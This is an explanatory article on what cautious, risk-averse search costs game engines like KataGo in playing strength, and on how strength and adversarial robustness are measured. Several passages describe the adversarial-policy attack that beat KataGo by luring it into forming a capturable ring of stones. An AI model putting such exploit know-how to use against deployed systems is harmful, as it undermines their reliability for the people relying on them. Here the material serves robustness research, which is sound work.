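# What risk-averse search costs in playing strength, and whether the trade for robustness is worth it

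## What cautious search is and how strength and robustness are measured

Programs that play chess, Go and similar games build a tree of possible continuations, estimate how good the positions at its tips are, and play the move with the best prospects. The estimates come from an evaluator, usually a neural network, which is sometimes wrong. Risk-averse search, or cautious search, scores a move below its average estimated value when the estimate is uncertain or the outcome may be bad. A cautious program passes up some moves that look best on average, but it should make fewer disastrous mistakes. Researchers can measure both how many more games it loses to normal opponents and how much less vulnerable it is to hostile ones.

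A result in Go shows why anyone would want the protection. KataGo is an open-source Go program far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat it, and this adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. The adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into one kind of position that KataGo's network evaluates wrongly. A search that penalized such positions might have avoided them.

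### How the search picks a move

KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows the tree unevenly because it focuses on moves that look promising. The basic version repeats three steps many times, then takes a fourth.

1. Select. The search walks down the tree from the current position. On the program's own turns it follows the move with the highest sum of two terms: the average value found so far beneath that move, and a bonus for moves that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns it follows the move that looks worst for the program, with a similar allowance for neglected moves.
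2. Evaluate. When the walk steps off the edge of the tree, the search adds the new position and runs the evaluator on it. KataGo's evaluator estimates the chance of winning. The network learned to do this by predicting the results of games that KataGo played against itself.
3. Back up. The new estimate enters the average of every position along the path.
4. Choose. When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, or draws one at random with odds that favour the most visited.

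The visit count is the number of positions the search examines before each move, and more visits usually mean stronger play. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional with no search and passes the best humans somewhere above 128 visits. Their 97.3 percent result came at 4,096 visits.

According to KataGo's documentation, the back-up step computes a position's value as a weighted average. The evaluator's own estimate has a weight of one, and the value of each position one move later is weighted by the number of times the search has visited it. The average includes no measure of how reliable each estimate is.

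### Three things that "risk" can mean

One source of risk is having too few samples. An average over five evaluations is less reliable than one over five thousand, so a move can look brilliant only because the search has barely examined it. Visiting the move more often fixes this. The standard tool for handling this risk is a lower confidence bound (LCB), which is the move's estimated value minus a margin that typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits.

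Evaluator error is harder to fix. A network learns from a limited set of positions and can be badly wrong on positions unlike them. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* that this uncertainty remains even when the program knows the rules perfectly, because it comes from the data behind the value estimates. A longer search with a faulty model converges on the best plan according to that model, which may be terrible in reality. In the Go attack, for example, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games to the adversary when it searched ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

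*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, notes that an evaluator trained on self-play learns a position's value under that style of play, which may differ from its objective value. If the network undervalues the key position in a winning line, the search abandons the line.

*Searching Beyond the Data* (2026) measures how much a learned evaluator's errors hurt ordinary play in simulated drafting, the phase of a team battle game in which two sides take turns picking characters. The experiment replaced the learned estimate of each team's value with the true value and changed nothing else. The evaluator's errors reduced performance by 1.6 points on average, with almost no loss in some simulated worlds and up to 6 points in others. The search's estimates were not inflated, despite the common worry that search seeks out positions the evaluator overrates. Its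 estimated value differed from the true value by −0.6 points, within the noise. However, no opponent in the test was looking for the evaluator's errors, as an adversary would, so the modest average losses tell us little about the worst case.

The remaining meaning is real chance in the outcome, as with dice, cards or a slippery road. The program may know the odds exactly and still get a bad result. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information* (2026) starts from expectiminimax, the classic method for such games, which evaluates the tips of the tree and passes the values back up, averaging over chance events. A risk-averse planner can aim at something other than the average. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) develops a tree search for conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst given fraction of outcomes. Chess and Go have no chance events, so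 caution in those games has to be about samples or the evaluator.

Some planners face several kinds of uncertainty at once. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes a search for an agent that does not know exactly which environment it is in. The search tree has layers for the agent's decisions, for chance, and for an imaginary adversary. Results from such settings may not transfer to Go, where a penalty on chancy outcomes would have no effect because the game has no chance events.

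### A penalty for doubt

The simplest cautious score is

score = value − k × uncertainty

where k sets the degree of caution and k = 0 gives back ordinary search. Suppose move A has an estimated value of 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.10, and move B has 0.56 with an uncertainty of 0.02. Ordinary search prefers A. With k = 1 the scores are 0.50 and 0.54, and the program plays B. The switch comes at k = 0.5. If A really was better, the program has just paid 0.04 for its caution, and it will pay something like that every time its doubts are unfounded.

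Oren and colleagues use the same formula with a plus sign, so their program seeks out uncertain positions during training to learn about them. A minus sign makes the search avoid those positions instead. In their method, each evaluation comes with an estimate of its uncertainty, which the search backs up to the top of the tree alongside the value. In a board game where only the final result counts, the uncertainty of one walk down the tree is that of the evaluation at its end. The search then averages these uncertainties over all walks through a move. Unlike the margin in a lower confidence bound, this average does not shrink merely because the number of visits grows. That seems right for a blind spot, since a thousand evaluations of similar positions by the same network can all contain the same mistake.

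A program can apply the penalty at different stages. The mildest option leaves the search unchanged and applies the penalty only when choosing the final move. KataGo does this in matches, where it selects moves by their lower confidence bound (LCB). *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that KataGo's creator turned this feature off in training because it slowed learning from self-play, although it made the program stronger in evaluation games. So caution about small samples need not reduce playing strength, and can increase it.

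Applying the penalty inside the tree, before values are averaged, changes both which lines the search explores and what kind of opponent it plans for. If the program subtracts the penalty from its own point of view throughout, uncertain positions look good for the opponent, so the search assumes the opponent will head for them. That assumption is fair for an adversary built to exploit this particular program, but poor for an ordinary opponent that is only trying to play well.

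A designer can also weight evaluations so that an untrusted one counts as less than a full visit. This is cautious only in a loose sense, because it discounts pessimistic estimates as much as optimistic ones.

Cautious search needs an uncertainty estimate that is high where the evaluator is wrong. In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game and collapsed shortly before the end, often one move before the decisive capture. A penalty based on the evaluator's own confidence would have done nothing. Oren and colleagues draw partly on how unfamiliar a position is relative to the training data. This is more promising, but experiments are needed to show whether such a measure would flag the positions in this attack.

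### Measuring strength

Strength is the result against ordinary opponents. The raw measure is the match score, the share of points won, with a draw as half a point. Elo ratings put match scores on a scale where differences add up. If a player scores a fraction W and loses L = 1 − W, the rating difference is

D = 400 × log10(W / L)

and a difference of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64 percent. Tseng and colleagues supply a useful example. They retrained KataGo to resist adversaries, then matched the original against the hardened version at 4,096 visits each. The original won 66 percent. Since 0.66 / 0.34 is 1.94, the gap is about 115 Elo. The fall in results that a safeguard causes against ordinary opponents, at equal computation, is its strength cost.

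The condition about computation matters because anything that slows evaluation leaves less time for search. *Rapfi* (2025), on an engine for the board game Gomoku, describes this trade-off for more accurate evaluation, and it applies to safeguards too. Wang and colleagues extrapolate that raising an early KataGo network from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 Elo, or roughly 150 points per doubling. On that estimate, a safeguard that doubles the time per evaluation loses about 150 points from the slowdown alone. Equal visit counts can stand in for equal time only when each visit takes equally long. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, checked this for two programs with the same network design and found that 800 rollouts took 1.39 seconds in both.

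Matches also have to be long. With 100 games between equal players and no draws, the 95 percent margin of error is about 10 percentage points, or 70 Elo. With the 1,024 games that Ota and colleagues play per evaluation, the margin falls to about 21 Elo. Detecting a loss of 10 Elo takes more than 4,600 games, so a small study that finds no significant loss may have missed a real one.

Measured strength also depends on the choice of opponents. Elo assumes that skill is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The Go attack violates this assumption, because KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Rated only on its games against KataGo, the adversary is about 620 points above a superhuman program, but rated against amateurs, it is below them. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that without a suitable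 form of transitivity, long-run ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports that near-copies of one agent can also distort the ratings, and *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) gives transitive games in which Elo still ranks the players wrongly. A test of a cautious program therefore needs a varied field of opponents, since a program may do well against its own relatives and badly against anyone with a different style.

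A rating from one pool therefore means little in another. Only differences between ratings matter, because the zero point is arbitrary. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), a study of the game Hex, fixes the zero using a program that plays small boards perfectly, but nobody has such an anchor for full-size Go. Ota and colleagues found that the ratings of unchanged agents shifted considerably when they altered the set of agents under evaluation, and warn against comparing Elo figures across papers. A 50-point loss in one study may represent the same drop in strength as a 100-point loss in another.

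### Measuring robustness

Game theory has an exact measure of robustness, called exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. An agent's exploitability is how far its average score falls below that value against the opponent that does best against it. In Go, if a win earns one point and each player takes each colour equally often, the value is 0.5 points per game. If an adversary wins 97.3 percent of its games against an agent, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

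The "at least" is unavoidable because finding the best possible opponent means going through the whole game tree, and Go has about 10^172 positions. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) proposed training an approximate best opponent with search and reinforcement learning. Their method converges to the true figure in small games, and in Go it learned to exploit a version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo follows. Such an attack can prove that a program has a weakness but not that it has none, because an attacker that fails may have stopped too soon.

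In similar work by Wang and colleagues, an adversary played about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. When its search reached a position with KataGo to move, it used KataGo's own network to choose the reply. It could query that network but had no access to its internals. The adversary found a way to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then captured. One of the team, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a KataGo bot without computer help, even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

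Almost any agent can be beaten with enough effort, so a win rate should be reported alongside the computation used to achieve it. Tseng and colleagues define one measure of robustness as the least computation needed to train an adversary to a given win rate, provided the adversary spends no more computation per move than its victim. The original adversary took 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor, which Wang and colleagues estimated at 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo and Tseng and colleagues later revised to 10 percent. About half of the adversary's training was enough to win 94 percent of games against a lightly patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. An attacker can always reach a 50 percent win rate by repeating the victim's entire training, so the maximum on this measure is 100 percent of the victim's training computation.

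The adversary must also be freshly trained against the agent under test. An agent trained against an old attack usually beats it but may still lose to a slight variation. Every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried lost to such a variation.

They add a human standard: a robust program should not make game-losing blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. Against the ring attacks, an amateur can capture the adversary's stones inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring, and almost always does.

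## What theory says about when caution costs strength

A penalty on uncertain moves can weaken a program's play only if it changes which move ranks first. If the program subtracts 0.10 from every move's score, it still plays the same moves. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) make the same point in *Valuing Winners* about experiments that compare several treatments. The loss from a wrong choice depends only on which treatment the decision-maker chooses, not on its estimated value.

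So the strength cost comes entirely from positions where the order flips. In the earlier example (move A at 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.10, move B at 0.56 with 0.02), the program with k = 1 gives up 0.04 by playing B, provided both estimates are unbiased. There is also a ceiling on what it can give up. The program prefers B only if A's lead is smaller than

k × (uncertainty of A − uncertainty of B)

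which is 0.08 here. A program whose uncertainty estimates hardly vary from move to move will therefore play almost like an ordinary one. It will also get almost no protection, because the protection comes from the same flips as the cost.

### Why the top move is usually overrated

The condition that estimates be unbiased tends to fail for the move ranked first. An evaluator can be right on average over all moves and still overrate its top choice, because picking the highest estimate favours moves that happen to be overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 but gets zero. With 30 options, the average is about 2.

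The bias shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the original paper reported. When neighbouring true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). The chooser still finds the best option 73 percent of the time at that separation. At three standard deviations, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the success rate rises to 98 percent.

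This alone does not justify caution. If all the estimates are equally noisy, a proper correction lowers the top ones without changing their order. Berman and colleagues recommend using uncorrected estimates to pick a winner whenever the treatments really differ, even though those estimates overstate how well the winner will perform.

Discounting starts to pay when some estimates are noisier than others, because the noisy ones crowd the top of the ranking. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a case from Pennsylvania, where six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3 percent, four times their share. Small schools have averages that swing more. The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the general average:

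adjusted value = m + b × (estimate − m), with b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here m is the average true value of comparable moves, τ is the typical spread of true values around m, and s is the error of this estimate. *SAGE* (2026), which applies the method to prompts for language models, explains that a precisely measured option keeps almost all of its observed value, while a very noisy one goes almost all the way back to the average.

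If comparable moves average 0.50 with a spread of 0.10, and the stated uncertainties are standard errors, A's estimate shrinks to 0.550 and B's to 0.558. The cautious program therefore gains 0.008 by choosing B, although it seemed to give up 0.04. With a spread of 0.20, A's estimate shrinks to 0.580 and B's to about 0.559, so the same choice loses roughly 0.02. The penalty formula has no term for the spread, so the choice of k has to account for it.

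Shrinkage also differs from a penalty in that it can raise an estimate. Suppose A were estimated at 0.40 and B at 0.44, with the same uncertainties as before and a spread of 0.10. Shrinkage moves A to 0.450 and B to 0.442, which ranks A, the uncertain move, higher. A penalty ranks B higher for any k. A flat penalty is therefore most likely to weaken play in bad positions, where the uncertain move may be the best chance left.

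It is less clear how much of this bias remains in a real search. Programs that play the most-visited move already choose one with a lot of evidence behind it, which limits the bias from small samples but not the bias from the evaluator's blind spots. *Searching Beyond the Data* found no inflation in its drafting experiment.

### Choosing from data that cannot grow

When the search budget runs out, the program has to choose a move from whatever evidence it has. Researchers in reinforcement learning study a clean version of this problem, in which an agent gets a fixed set of data and must commit to a choice. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, consider a set of options with differing numbers of samples. Their agent picks the option with the highest

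average + a / √(number of samples)

The rule is pessimistic when a is negative, neutral when a is zero, and optimistic when a is positive. The pessimistic rule amounts to choosing by lower confidence bound.

They proved that all three rules have nearly the same worst case. For any a within a standard range, the worst expected loss is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest that any rule could achieve. This undercuts several earlier papers that presented pessimism as the optimal choice, since a deliberately reckless agent has a guarantee that is nearly as good.

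The rules perform differently on particular problems. Pessimism does well when at least one good option has plenty of samples. Optimism does well when the samples are concentrated on the bad options, because the agent can rule those out and choose an option with few samples. The neutral rule has a strong guarantee only on problems where the other two also do well.

Optimism works well only if the data reveal every bad option, which becomes less likely as the number of options grows. With two options, pessimism and optimism each have the better guarantee half the time. With ten options, of which a random five are well sampled, pessimism has the better guarantee in at least 251 cases out of 252. These guarantees are upper bounds on the loss, not actual losses, but in simulations too, the share of problems on which pessimism came first approached 100 percent as the number of options grew.

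A Go position often has hundreds of legal moves, and pessimism should work even better in tree search than in random sampling, because tree search sends most of its visits to moves that look good. This fits with KataGo becoming stronger when it chose its final move by lower confidence bound. But a pessimistic rule may play a thoroughly examined bad move if the search uses up its budget on moves that fail one after another and finds a promising alternative just before time runs out.

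Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule is best on every problem. Any rule that does well on one problem will, on some other problem, lose arbitrarily many times more than the best rule for that problem. But pessimism does have a different guarantee when every true value lies within its own known margin of its estimate. The option the pessimist picks is worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound. The pessimist therefore loses at most twice the best option's margin, however uncertain the other estimates are. A neutral chooser has no such guarantee, because a large overestimate of any one option can mislead it.

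Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) argue in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* that overestimating a plan's value is more dangerous than underestimating it. A single large overestimate is enough to cause a bad choice, whereas underestimates do harm only if they affect every good plan. Most tasks also have many bad plans and few good ones, so an accidental overestimate is probably of a bad plan. Their bound on the loss includes a pessimism parameter between 0 and 1. Raising it gives more weight to uncertainty about the good plans and less to the largest uncertainty about any plan, and the best setting is usually between the two extremes.

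They tested this on a small gridworld and four simplified Atari games, with data that ranged from near-optimal play to random play. The neutral agent did well on random data, which covered most situations, and badly on near-optimal data, which covered few. The pessimistic agent mostly did well on both, except on Freeway, where it barely improved on copying the data while the neutral agent came close to optimal play on some of the data mixtures. KataGo learns from games between strong copies of itself, which looks more like the near-optimal data, where the neutral agent did badly.

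In their Atari experiments, Buckman and colleagues penalized any departure from the behaviour in the data because they had no usable uncertainty estimate for neural networks. Unlike a penalty tied to actual uncertainty, this one does not fade as data accumulate, and even unlimited data might not bring the agent to the best policy. An uncertainty-based penalty should reduce playing strength less as the evaluator improves.

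### Averaging the worst outcomes in a game

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) usually addresses chance in the outcome itself, rather than the doubt about estimates discussed so far. *Beyond Expected Values* gives a simple example with two actions. One always returns 5, and the other returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 5, but over the worst half of outcomes the first averages 5 and the second averages 0.

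Applied to a game that ends only in a win or a loss, CVaR behaves oddly. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, let p be the probability of winning, and let t be the fraction of worst outcomes that the agent averages. Losses make up 1 − p of all outcomes. If that is at least t, the worst fraction consists entirely of losses and the score is 0. Otherwise it contains all the losses plus a share t − (1 − p) of wins, so in general

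CVaR = max(0, (p − 1 + t) / t)

When a move's winning probability p is above 1 − t, its score rises with p, so the agent ranks such moves exactly as an ordinary program would. Moves below that threshold all score zero. At t = 0.25, a move that wins 90 percent of the time scores 0.6 and one that wins 80 percent scores 0.2, but a move that wins 74 percent of the time scores the same as one that always loses. If every move wins less than 75 percent of the time, as at the start of a game between equal players, the agent is indifferent among them.

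Breaking ties by winning probability makes a CVaR agent play just like an ordinary program. With only two possible results, that probability describes the whole distribution, so there is nothing else for CVaR to rank by. This kind of caution therefore offers no protection, and it can wreck play if ties are handled carelessly.

Draws change that, because moves can now differ in how they spread their results. Count a draw as half a point and compare two moves:

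| | Win | Draw | Loss | Average score | CVaR at t = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.600 | 0.10 |
| Move B | 5% | 93% | 2% | 0.515 | 0.46 |

Out of 100 games, the worst 25 results would be 20 losses and 5 draws with A, and 2 losses and 23 draws with B. The cautious agent therefore plays B and gives up an average of 0.085 points a game. An average score of 0.600 corresponds to an Elo lead of about 70, and 0.515 to a lead of about 10, so an agent that makes this trade in every game loses about 60 Elo.

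Making the agent slightly less cautious does not help in this example, because it keeps choosing B until t exceeds 0.78, when it is averaging nearly four-fifths of all outcomes. If the agent is extremely cautious, with t at 0.02 or below, it has no preference because both moves score zero.

The example assumes that the probabilities are correct, so giving up the 60 points only reduces the number of losses. A player may want that when a draw is enough to win a tournament. It doesn't help against an adversary unless the evaluator also happens to be more accurate in the quieter positions.

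### Penalties that pile up with depth

A planner can apply a risk measure once, to the final outcomes of a whole plan, or at every level of the tree. Applying it at every level can make the agent far more cautious than its setting suggests. Gagne and Dayan (2021) show this in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* with a small decision tree and CVaR at t = 0.1. The agent can accept a certain loss of 4 or take a gamble that wins 2 with probability 0.9. Once on the gamble's bad branch, the agent almost always ends at 0, but it has a 0.001 probability of losing 5 through a chain of further one-in-ten accidents.

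Applied once to the whole plan, CVaR gives such an unlikely loss almost no weight. Applied at every level, it counts only the worst tenth of outcomes each time. The last accident is the worst tenth of its stage, so that stage scores −5. That stage is in turn the worst tenth of the one before, and so on back to the start, so the whole plan scores −5. The agent then takes the certain loss of 4 instead.

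*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011) sets out a standard result: a risk measure such as CVaR equals an ordinary average under the least favourable probabilities from a permitted set. For CVaR at t = 0.1, that set allows an imaginary opponent to make any bad event up to ten times as likely. When the measure is applied at each level of the search, the opponent can do this every time, so four one-in-ten accidents in a row are treated as certain. Managers told the researchers they feared such assessments would be "overly conservative". Iancu and colleagues also caution that repeating a risk measure does not always overstate the risk compared with applying it once.

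Planners accept the compounding because the alternative can make an agent abandon its plans. In the original tree, without the added accidents, Gagne and Dayan describe a plan that looks best from the start. It accepts a small risk in an unlikely branch because that branch also offers a better likely result. Once the agent reaches the branch, the small risk makes up the worst tenth of the remaining outcomes, so the agent switches to a different move. A game program with this flaw would head for a position to play a particular continuation, then choose a different move when it got there.

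The entropic risk measure, which weights bad outcomes exponentially, avoids the dilemma because a planner can compute it level by level and still get the value for the plan as a whole. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for this reason. The paper's guarantee on how fast the search converges worsens exponentially as risk aversion rises. Strong caution may therefore reduce playing strength indirectly, by requiring more search before the program's scores are reliable.

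A plain uncertainty penalty also adds up with depth. A deduction of 0.02 at each of ten levels comes to 0.20, enough to turn a good position into a doubtful one. This would be harmless, by the ranking argument, if every line lost the same total. But in an unevenly grown tree, the program deducts more from lines it has searched deeply, which biases it towards lines it has barely searched. Penalizing only the evaluation at the end of each line avoids this problem, as in the backed-up uncertainty of Oren and colleagues.

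How the search treats the opponent's moves can matter as much as the size of the penalty. Suppose the program must choose between moves C and D. After C, the opponent has two replies. The first leaves the program with a value of 0.55 and an uncertainty of 0.02, and the second with a value of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.15. D leads to a position worth 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.02. An ordinary opponent answers C with the first reply, so C is worth 0.55 and is the better move.

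With k = 1 and the penalty subtracted from the program's point of view throughout, the replies to C score 0.53 and 0.45, and the program assumes the opponent will choose the second. D scores 0.48, so the program plays D and gives up 0.05 against an ordinary opponent. Against an adversary that knows the position after the second reply is much worse than it looks, D may well be the right choice.

A designer might instead make both sides cautious, subtracting the penalty from each side's own point of view. In the search, the opponent then also avoids the uncertain reply, so C scores 0.53 and the program plays C. This loses no strength against an ordinary opponent in this position, but it relies on the opponent avoiding exactly the positions that an adversary looks for, so it would offer little protection against something like the Go attack.

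### Whether a zero-sum game has to involve a trade-off

All these costs come from imperfect estimates or from a goal other than the average score. Tseng and colleagues argue that in Go there is "no fundamental trade-off" between ordinary and worst-case performance. No opponent, ordinary or adversarial, can expect to beat an equilibrium strategy over games with both colours. A perfect player would also have no uncertainty about any position, so every penalty would be zero, and cautious and ordinary search would choose the same moves.

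No program plays full-size Go perfectly, and limited computation brings back the conflict between strength and robustness. A network has a fixed size and a fixed amount of training, so training on strange positions that only an adversary would create leaves less for normal ones. Tseng and colleagues played 18 percent of their training games against an adversary, whereas KataGo's own training started a few tenths of a percent of games from adversarial positions. They say they are more willing than KataGo's developer to lose some average strength.

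The equilibrium argument is also limited because a strategy that is guaranteed not to lose may not score highly against a mixed field. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each option at random a third of the time. It averages half a point per game against someone who always plays rock, while a player who notices the habit and always plays paper scores a full point. In chess, if perfect play leads to a draw, an equilibrium player could steer every game towards a draw and still meet its guarantee. A program that sets problems for fallible opponents would finish above it in most tournaments. Experiments in poker have measured how much a player gives up against fallible opponents by playing safely.

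Researchers in image classification have debated the same question for longer, and the conflict between robustness and accuracy may be more fundamental there. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task that makes this conflict unavoidable. Each example has one reliable feature that matches the correct label 95 percent of the time, and many faint features that are almost useless on their own but give more than 99 percent accuracy when averaged. An attacker who can shift every feature slightly can reverse all the faint ones at once. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is 95 percent accurate with or without the attack. Any classifier that reaches 99 percent on normal examples gets at most 19 percent under attack, however much data it is trained on.

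Unlike a Go opponent, this attacker corrupts the evidence the classifier sees, so the best answer for a given input depends on whether an attacker is present. In Go, both players see the whole board, and a position's value under perfect play is the same against any opponent.

Even for images, critics doubt that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the distance between images of different classes in four standard datasets was well over twice the size of the changes attackers usually make, apart from a handful of mislabelled or noisy examples. They proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust when the classes are this far apart, and attributed the observed trade-off to training methods that generalize poorly to new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust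 Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning, and emphasizes the amount of training data.

The trade-off has nevertheless lasted. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, models built to resist one common type of attack are on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate on normal images than the best standard models. The gap is 7.6 points when the standard models have the same architecture. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still calls the trade-off hard to handle. Nobody has trained a perfect classifier in the six years since the proof that one could exist, so the existence of perfect play in Go is weak evidence that Go programs can become robust with little loss of strength.

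Caution can improve performance when data is scarce. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on few examples, robust training raised normal accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits, and it lowered accuracy only as the data grew. Game search follows a similar pattern. Discounting estimates helps most where the evidence is thin and uneven, and a fixed discount starts to weaken play as the estimates improve.

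## Matches between engines and planning tests that put a price on caution

Developers of game engines usually test a new rule by playing the program against a copy without it. In Go, several rules that account for uncertainty have made programs stronger in these tests. In planning tasks with chance events, cautious search has often reduced average return by a fifth or more. These results are compatible because most of the Go rules use uncertainty to decide what to examine or how much to trust the result, while the cautious planners deliberately choose options with a lower average return.

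### Picking the final move in Go

Choosing the final move by lower confidence bound (LCB) came to KataGo from Leela Zero, an earlier open-source Go program whose developers were experimenting with it in 2019. Suppose a search of about 1,500 visits ends with three candidates, and single evaluations beneath each move scatter with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the margin is two standard errors, the candidates compare as follows:

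| Move | Visits | Average value | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 900 | 0.520 | 0.013 | 0.507 |
| Q | 600 | 0.545 | 0.016 | 0.529 |
| R | 5 | 0.600 | 0.179 | 0.421 |

A program that plays the move with the highest average picks R, which has only five evaluations. One that plays the most-visited move picks P, while the LCB rule picks Q, which now has a higher average than P and has also been evaluated many times.

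Before LCB, programs usually played the most-visited move. LCB is less cautious than that rule because it lets the program switch to a better move that the search discovered late. So the finding that LCB made KataGo stronger in evaluation games does not show that extra caution leaves playing strength intact. A match against the highest-average rule would come closer to measuring the effect of caution, but that rule would probably lose badly because it picks moves like R.

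KataGo's early matches against Leela Zero, at 1,600 visits per move, do not help to isolate the effect, since both programs used LCB.

Tseng and colleagues reported that the same rule slowed learning in self-play training. A likely reason is that a network learns most from positions it misjudges, and a rule that avoids moves the search has barely examined keeps some of those positions out of the training data.

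### Evaluations that count for less when the network expects to be wrong

Since version 1.9.0, released in June 2021, KataGo has also used an estimate of its evaluator's own error. KataGo's documentation describes how the network learns to produce it:

1. During self-play, the search records its estimate of the program's chances at every turn.
2. For each position, the training process averages the search's estimates over the following turns. Each turn counts five-sixths as much as the one before, so on a full-size board the average looks about six turns ahead.
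3. One output of the network learns to predict this average.
4. Another output learns to predict the squared gap between that prediction and the average that actually followed. The network does the same for the score in points.

Training prevents the error output from influencing the value output, because the network could otherwise make its errors easier to predict by changing its value estimates.

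During a game, the search gives less weight to evaluations with larger predicted errors. A built-in minimum error limits how much any single evaluation can count. After looking at positions by hand, the developer had the impression that the predicted error is low in calm positions, jumps when a fight breaks out, and falls once the fight is settled.

The rule is not always cautious, because its weighting can raise a move's average as well as lower it. If two positions beneath the same move have a doubtful evaluation of 0.70 with a weight of 0.5 and a more trusted one of 0.50 with a weight of 1.5, the weighting lowers the average from 0.60 to 0.55. If the doubtful evaluation is 0.30 instead, the weighting raises the average from 0.40 to 0.45.

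The weights also affect where the search goes next. KataGo gives neglected moves a bonus that shrinks as they accumulate visits, and a visit with an uncertain evaluation counts as only a fraction of a visit. If a move has had 100 visits that count as half each, its bonus is nearly twice what it would be if they counted in full. The search therefore explores moves with uncertain evaluations more, rather than avoiding them.

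Version 1.9.0 also began scaling the search's exploration bonus with the standard deviation of the results beneath each position. If every difference in value between moves doubled, the bonus would also have to double to produce the same search, so a fixed bonus cannot suit both a quiet opening and a sharp fight. When results vary widely, a move that looks poor after a few visits is more likely to turn out well, so the search spends more time on alternatives.

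Together the two changes gained about 75 Elo over the preceding release, or an expected score of 61 percent. Tuning the old version's fixed exploration bonus would have gained about 25 of those points, and the gain over that tuned version was about 50 Elo, or an expected score of 57 percent. KataGo's documentation does not list the number of games behind these figures or separate the effects of the two changes. A real gain of 50 Elo would show up clearly in a few hundred games, so the changes probably did make the engine stronger, but how much of the gain comes from the error estimates is unknown.

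The opponent in this comparison was also a closely related program, so the gain may differ against one from another family. Neither program targeted flaws in the other's evaluator, so the 50 points measure only playing strength.

This error estimate may not stop an adversary, because the network learns to predict how far its evaluation will differ from the result of KataGo's own search a few turns later. In the ring attack, the network and the search gave similar evaluations for most of the game and both were wrong, so the recorded error would have been small. Comparing the evaluation with a much later search, or with the final result, would catch the mistake, but it would also count ordinary blunders later in the game as evaluator error.

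### Correcting errors and looking for good surprises

Another way to deal with evaluator error is to correct it during the search, as KataGo does. Suppose the network rates a sequence of moves highly, but deeper search keeps showing that it turns out badly. The same sequence may appear in hundreds of branches, and an ordinary search repeats the mistake in each one.

KataGo groups positions by the last two moves and by the pattern of stones in the 5×5 area around the latest one. For each group, it keeps a running average of how far the network's estimate exceeded the value found by searching deeper. It then subtracts 35 percent of that average from the network's estimates for positions in the group. If a sequence keeps turning out better than expected, the correction raises its value. KataGo's developer puts the gain at 30 to 60 Elo.

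This is closer to the shrinkage formula than to a flat penalty, because it depends on evidence about the direction of the error. If a program has evidence only that an evaluation is unreliable, it can avoid the position or examine it further. If the evidence also shows that the evaluation is usually too high, the program can lower it. Again, this works only if the deeper search discovers the mistake.

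KataGo's "optimistic policy", added in June 2023, leans the other way. The network's policy is the part that suggests moves for the search to try. KataGo trains an additional policy mainly on positions where things soon went much better than expected for the player to move. It measures the surprise as

z = (what followed − what the network predicted) / predicted error

and calculates this for both the winning chances and the score. A position gets close to full weight in training when either surprise is well above 1.5. If both are zero, it gets about 2 percent. In effect, this policy learns which moves a player makes when there is a strong tactic that the network has not noticed.

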